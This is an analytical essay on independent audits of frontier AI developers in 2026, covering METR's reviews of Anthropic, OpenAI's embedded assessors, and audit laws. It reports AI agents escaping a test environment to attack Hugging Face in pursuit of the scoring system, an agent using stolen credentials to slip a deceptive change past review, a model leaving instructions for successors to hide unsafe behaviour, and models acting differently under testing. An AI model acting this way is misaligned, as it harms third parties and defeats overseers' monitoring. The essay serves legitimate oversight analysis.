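METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR based the public report on those facts and on public sources. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

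This gave the companies no veto over METR's conclusions, but until a company approved its private facts for release, it could leave the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part, for instance if it disliked its private report. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Suppose METR begins 100 reviews, 20 of them turn out badly for the company, and companies stop half of those 20. Readers see 90 reviews, of which 11% are bad instead of 20%. They can tell that ten are missing if METR can say which reviews it has begun, as it could in the spring of 2026, but not if companies can exit silently.

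Anthropic had more say over the text of another METR assessment, the September 2026 pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) says it was not paid for the work, had ten business days of access for testing, and did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

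METR seems to depend on Anthropic more for access than for money. In August 2026 it announced it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it can't review private evidence unless a company agrees to share it, and METR says the need to keep good working relationships affected how it designed the pilot.

### A light review and a deep one

In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The reviews were based on very different amounts of evidence.

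In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had asked the company more than two dozen questions for its March review. Anthropic again had a veto and a right to redact, and again removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

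For the November review, METR investigated much more deeply, using a private version of the risk report and extensive other data that Anthropic shared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

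These two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold should be reached before the danger becomes serious. The first gives some reassurance that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in July. The second bears on whether Anthropic had recognised a warning under its own policy, which is the decision that self-certification leaves to the developer.

METR published its wider findings on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads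 the evidence to mean that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". That is firmer than METR's official wording, but she was giving her own reading of the October findings, while the official wording concerned the models of July. Because the plausible range is so wide, reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a threshold within it has been crossed.

Readers can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second reader is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but only Anthropic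 and METR could read this evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The safety argument is plausible, since helping others speed up AI research would worsen the risk METR was describing. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business as it prepares to go public, and outsiders can't tell which passages were removed for which reason. A second assessor with the same access could test METR's reading of the evidence without publishing any of it.

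The contrast with the earlier reviews shows why few redactions should not be taken as a sign of good access. Anthropic removed nothing from the review that relied on one document, but it removed most of the best evidence from the most in-depth assessment.

### New terms from October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

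According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. METR is so far the only assessor on the highest of three tiers. Assessors on the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Assessors on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

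Neither of the reviews METR published after the announcement was done under these terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under the old ones, and McCandlish described the investigation behind the November review as separate from the new scheme. The permitted redactions listed in the two news reports don't obviously cover general facts about what makes research faster, so the new terms might have required Anthropic to leave more of the November evidence unredacted. But the lists may be incomplete. The first serious dispute will show more about how the terms work than the announcement does.

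### Which faults came back

Anthropic responded to each of METR's first three reviews. It corrected its account of training pressure in 2025, revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 3 March 2026, and planned the two corrections to the survey description that spring. These changes made the reports more accurate, but METR's broader complaints about the strength of the reasoning were harder to resolve.

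Doubts about models that recognise tests appeared in both sabotage reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic listed as a limitation that such recognition might be more common than it believed. This is more candid, but the limitation remains. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes some objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

METR's complaint in May about acceleration short of full automation also became more pressing. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, though there is no evidence that METR's complaint was the reason. By November the disagreement was about whether a threshold had been crossed, and METR had gone from criticising Anthropic's argument to questioning where Anthropic stood under its own policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of this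 in the following weeks.

A model's public record supported METR's agreement in both March and May. METR can no longer rely on such a record as much, because the August report also covers unreleased models, which have no public record. If only a developer's employees use its most capable model, an outsider needs inside access to learn much about it.

METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five reviews. The risk may have been low each time, and METR was willing to say in its May review that it would have reached a different view with less evidence. But METR is a single grader, and nobody has published an independent regrade of its scores. The August report includes a review of part of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. AI judges in Afrasyab's medical study tended to favour their own company's models, so Claude's review is a poor substitute for a second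 outside reader.

### Reviewing Mythos 5.1 from the outside

In September 2026, a separate group of reviewers used only public evidence to examine Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not give a well-resourced team the highly specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached this threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2. Like METR in May, they accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it.

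Their main objection also concerned the judgement of a few people. Anthropic had relied on experts to decide whether the model's strategic judgement and ideas were good enough to be dangerous. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A small panel can be right, but, as with the survey of 16 employees, replacing a few members might have changed the answer.

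The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a biology test on designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources, but their own prices imply a somewhat higher range. A million tokens would cost $50, and two to three hours of a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, excluding either side's computing costs. The comparison is rough, but it supports their request that Anthropic raise the token limit and show whether the score rises with it.

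They could not find out whether it would. METR could send Anthropic questions, and learned about the missing survey answer that way. These reviewers had only the published documents, but they needed nobody's permission to publish, and readers can check every step of their argument against the same documents.

The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind such a finding and to ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, including those from autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no comparable outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

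## Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders got unusual access at OpenAI in 2026 because its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR's report on the attack, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

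The attack led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise outsiders far more access. By November, safety researchers were accusing the company of breaking that promise.

### Six days and seven questions

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the return visits they reviewed more data and ran more experiments, because the data behind their earlier drafts had gaps. OpenAI deserves some credit for this access, but the investigators needed its permission for each visit.

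The investigation covered seven agreed questions about events between 7 and 13 July. Critics objected that the agents had been active before and after those dates, and that the questions didn't cover why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the obvious experiment of testing the same model in a slightly different situation.

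The investigators took no payment. OpenAI supplied the AI models they used for the analysis, which would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, and it had the right to redact their report. Declining a fee removes one reason to go easy on a company, but investigators still need the company to invite them to investigate the next incident.

METR and Redwood's work was closer to an accident investigation than to an audit. They had non-public evidence but no stated standard to compare it with. They could establish what the agents had done, but nobody had asked them to assess whether OpenAI had followed its own safety policies. They also lacked the powers of some accident investigators, because they saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The House committee that examined the 737 MAX, by contrast, obtained internal documents that Boeing had never shown the FAA.

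### AI agents reading about AI agents

Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, not counting the agents' private reasoning. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

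GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. METR's report describes one case where that involvement may have mattered. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent description. The AI that read the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI recheck the case, the second AI suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

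METR had no specific evidence that either AI had played down the behaviour on purpose. But a second AI judge may share the mistakes of the first, which is the problem Afrasyab's medical study raised. Models from another company might have made different mistakes, although OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's model reading its transcripts.

Investigators can also read a random sample of transcripts themselves, but a short visit limits how much they can learn from it. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents has one transcript, and the AI readers have misjudged 34 of those transcripts. Investigators who read 100 transcripts chosen at random would miss all 34 about one time in 20.

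METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses.

### A promise of employee-like access

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems instead of checking a model or document once. Altman matched the pledge on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

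Employee-level access is a vague standard, because employees of the same company can have very different access. METR gave it a more useful meaning in October, when it proposed a way to assess the alignment of unreleased models (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended). According to the proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, outsiders running experiments would ideally have access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. An assessor studying deception could then ask to see whatever OpenAI's own deception researchers can see, but not the company's payroll.

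OpenAI had already published its own account of what assessors should do. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its *safety cases*, structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether training rewards deception, and whether staff followed a safety case's conditions. They would also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and how agents behave when they encounter access controls. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

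This list includes some awkward questions, although a developer that writes the list can leave them out. Checking whether staff followed a safety case's conditions would be an audit in the full sense, with the company's own commitments as the standard.

### Three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups. thezvi reports that the official reason was inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no view on whether the dismissals were justified.

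Mikita Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. According to NPR, Korbak later called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

These accounts don't contradict each other, because the three researchers may have broken a rule and also been right about the pledge. Their criticism deserves some caution, since they had just lost their jobs and had reason to be angry with their employer, but readers can check much of it against the November agreements.

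Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more careful about talking to assessors, which thezvi calls a potential chilling effect. Boeing had a similar problem with representatives who were afraid to report undue pressure. A written rule on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed before the assessor arrives, would protect both confidential information and employees.

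### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company was under pressure to act, with California suing it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and that it linked the assessments to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. In the table, a *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

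| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Do models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and what did its own tests miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
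| Transluce (six weeks) | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and approved staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Can analysis of a model's internal workings help to monitor and debug its training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

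The agreements cover very different kinds of work. Transluce will mostly conduct a review but may also run its own tests. This could detect weak elicitation in OpenAI's alignment tests. A further assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would add information on how test results affect model release decisions.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish matters because a developer's most capable models may be the ones it hasn't released. For example, OpenAI had shelved the release of its next Astra model over safety worries. If Transluce found that the alignment tests worked well on public models but badly on a model like that, the public might learn only the result for public models.

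METR will study *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. This is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because a model that cheats the scoring gets rewarded for it. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and choose its experiments. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two organisations haven't settled the scope.

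Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation, where outsiders add to the developer's expertise. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work adds little to the evidence for OpenAI's safety claims.

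### What Apollo can establish in four months

Apollo's assignment comes closest to what an assessor had requested in advance. On 1 October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue developing advanced models safely. They are that training did not reward *subversion* (a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control), that strong tests show no tendency towards it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice it. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess all four.

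The concern is realistic. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo had asked for deep and lasting access, but the access it got covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. Its conclusions could therefore be sound for the models it examined but not hold for the next one. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or reveal intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

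The claim about internal use is especially hard to verify, because a single exception would refute it. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions. An assessor who examines 10,000 sessions at random has less than a 10% chance of finding an example, and needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Apollo will also see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, and searching that should be far more efficient. But if the monitors miss the subtlest attempts, a search of the flagged sessions will miss them too. The result will depend heavily on whether Apollo can also show that the monitoring works.

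Apollo and OpenAI have previously worked together to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and showed that models behave differently when they know someone is testing them. This experience should help a team that has only four months, but an assessor can also become attached to methods it helped develop.

### From a conversation to a published finding

Apollo can't simply publish what employees tell it. For example, an approved engineer might say that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo then finds this in the training records or shows it with its own test, it can report the finding as its own work, subject to OpenAI's requests for redactions.

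If Apollo can't establish the fact independently, it can ask OpenAI for an *attestation*, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said. Apollo may publish the information if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the information, but it may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports.

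Requiring confirmation makes sense because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a rumour in an assessor's report would look like a finding. A formal statement also puts the company on record, so anyone who later discovers it was false can hold the company responsible. METR's checklist for Anthropic worked similarly in 2025.

A refusal would still leave readers unsure, because it would be a reason for suspicion but far from proof that OpenAI was hiding something damaging. Suppose Apollo requests 20 attestations, 4 of which concern something damaging. OpenAI declines 2 of those 4, and also 2 of the other 16 because they involve trade secrets. Half of the refused requests then concern something damaging, compared with a fifth of all requests.

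The procedure may also expose the employee. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants attested, and if only a few approved people knew the fact, OpenAI might easily guess who mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an engineer could reasonably decide to say less. Apollo could reduce the risk of exposure by looking for documentary evidence first and requesting attestations in batches, so that no request closely follows a particular interview.

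### Better terms than in 2025

The new publication rules are still better than those outside testers accepted a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with them. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing their research. Confidential information included unreleased models, everything those models produced, and the testers' own work based on them, so a tester who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

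One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so a tester might not have been free to explain what prevented it from speaking. Another ended the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, though by then the information would probably concern an obsolete model.

OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. It offered every assessor payment, in money or free use of its models, though some declined. OpenAI said that payment never depended on the results. This avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors may still want future contracts, as the paid auditors in Gujarat did.

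Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can list questions it couldn't assess and say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

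This prevents a heavily redacted report from looking complete. It doesn't let readers check the conclusion, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic showed.

### How far the terms fall short of the pledge

The gap between the pledge and the agreements is clearest in METR's case. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour across a developer's models. It had also asked to examine internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the proposal. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking skills, so an assessor confined to one training run could easily miss a similar incident.

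Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Those two, apparently Apollo and Transluce, can talk only to people OpenAI has approved. She argues that employees help outsiders by telling them what they are missing.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose 100 people work on a model and 5 of them know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 100, chosen at random, has about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If OpenAI picks the 20 and all five work on a team it didn't think relevant, the chance is zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but it has to know whom to suggest.

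Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. Internal messages can show what people knew before anyone wrote an official account, as Boeing's internal documents did. But Slack also holds personal conversations and commercial plans. CNA reports that AI companies worry embedded assessors could take such information to rivals. OpenAI could partly address both concerns by opening only the channels where staff discuss the models under assessment.

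thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. This is the most serious omission, though it has received less attention than Slack. OpenAI's September document had asked assessors to check whether staff followed the conditions of its safety cases. Its November agreements cover training, tests and monitoring. These are important, but a company can have excellent tests and still ignore the results when a release is due.

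Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams, and that it gave each assessor different terms. (The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) Some variation is reasonable, because a team studying training needs different records from one studying tests. The right to approve individuals is more worrying. A company needs to check that people who will see its secrets are trustworthy, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic.

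### Whether the lack of a standard is an excuse

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practices. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

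Many of the reply's practical points are fair. Nobody has an established procedure for letting outsiders use an AI company's internal systems, and a pilot can reveal security problems before more people get access. Limiting each assessor to one area also lets it investigate that area properly, which the Hugging Face investigators had little time to do. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin thinks METR's assignment is extremely narrow, but he still calls the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

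But the pledge contained its own standard, so the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap between the agreements and the pledge. OpenAI knows which systems its alignment researchers can open, whom they can talk to and which messages they can read. It could have given assessors the same permissions and listed the exceptions with reasons. Anthropic had also set a precedent in October with the access it gave METR.

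thezvi takes both sides of this seriously. He welcomes the agreements, since no one was forcing OpenAI to sign them and most of the partners are credible, but he says plainly that they don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems the right judgement. Compared with the contracts of 2025, the agreements give outsiders more to examine and more freedom to describe what they couldn't see. Compared with the promise of September, they are a retreat unless OpenAI extends them.

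### The state of both pledges in December 2026

The terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR are closer to the September pledge, since METR needs no approval to publish, whereas OpenAI's assessors publish after the company redacts confidential information. But the arrangement covers only one assessor, and METR did its October and November reviews under older terms.

OpenAI's agreements were too recent for any assessment to be complete by early December. Even if Transluce started on the day of the announcement, its six weeks would end on 28 December, and Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027. Apollo has promised one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Those reports should identify any questions Apollo couldn't assess, which will give outsiders their first detailed account of how OpenAI used its power to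 choose interviewees and withhold evidence.

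## Audit requirements in law and in the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own assessors and decided how much to show them, and either company could offer less next time. A law can take some of those decisions away from the developer. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California had passed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The European Union had a voluntary code that calls for outside evaluators, and a regulator that can test models itself. Six companies had signed a promise at the White House, and a bill in Congress would require audits throughout the United States.

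### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also describes the audit terms of the Illinois act. The audits apply to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The developer hires the auditor, who can see any materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

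The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also lists who took part, what information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report. The public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

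These terms address auditor independence mainly through disclosure. An auditor must disclose any conflict of interest in the report, but customers and investors may never learn of it because a high-level summary can omit it.

Penalties for repeat violations run into the millions of dollars, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer might earn far more than that by releasing a model early, so the penalty might not deter a violation even if the auditor were certain to catch it.

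Under Illinois law, an auditor will check whether a company kept its promises, which none of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to do. But checking companies against their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had deviated from wording as vague as Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function".

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the annual audit requirement as the notable difference between the Illinois act and both the RAISE Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, with results sent to California's attorney general, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

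### California's register and its voluntary verifiers

When the Assembly committee reviewed the subject in July 2026, California's legislature had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. The two laws the governor signed in September regulate the auditors, and MLex (2026) describes them as groundwork for later audit requirements.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and why they consider their methods accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law doesn't require auditors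 to pass a competence test before they register.

The rules of conduct are stricter. Auditors can't have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. They can't audit their own work, which would rule out a firm that had designed the developer's controls. Anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't discuss taking a job with the client while they take part in the audit. The final law lets them start talks as soon as their work ends, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have barred them from joining the client for a year afterwards.

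The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in evidence or access, much as Apollo can under its agreement with OpenAI. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards, if the audit covers them. The auditor has to give this report only to the client and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's or for backchecks. This is a serious weakness, because a client who receives a lenient report has no reason to complain. The law does protect an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, and they may be the only other people who know about it.

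Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of the law's rules on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. This should make it easier for large accounting firms to take on AI audits. These firms know how to test internal controls, but they have less experience judging whether a weak harness led a test to understate a model's abilities.

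The second law, SB 813, creates *independent verification organisations*, a category of auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending it. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

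SB 813 explicitly makes it optional for developers to hire one of these organisations. The version the Assembly committee examined in July would have gone further, with a seven-member commission writing both minimum and advanced safety standards. In the final law, the agency consults working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### Outside evaluators and the regulator in Europe

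The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the large American developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

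Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

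The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can do this work. But if a developer offers poor access or too little time, suitable evaluators may all decline, and the developer could then cite the failed search to claim the exception. The code's promise of adequate access, information and time for evaluators partly guards against this.

The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

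This power comes closest to the Gujarat reform, because the company doesn't choose the assessor or control its pay. However, the Commission decides when to use it. If developers believe the Commission rarely will, the prospect of an evaluation will do little to keep their claims honest.

### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team audit whether the monitoring works, and have a committee of independent directors oversee both the monitoring and the audits.

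The companies also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For example, if a company intends its filter to block 60% of dangerous requests and it does, the assessor could approve the filter without asking whether 60% is enough.

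Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. There is no legal penalty for breaking the promise.

That is a fair description of the legal position, but the accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense, which will make it harder for them to oppose compulsory audits in principle.

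### The FRONTIER Act bill

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This could make it harder for a company to pass an audit by promising very little. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, and it would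 give developers up to a year after enactment before their audits begin.

The government would license the auditors and could revoke a licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model and also sponsored California's SB 813, praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. But Fathom wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

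An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required verification twice a year and given verifiers unredacted materials and access to staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft included a three-year limit on state regulation. Such a limit could replace the Illinois audits with federal ones, or leave no audits in place if the federal ones started late.

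### Who chooses, pays, sees and acts

In most of these arrangements, the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor.

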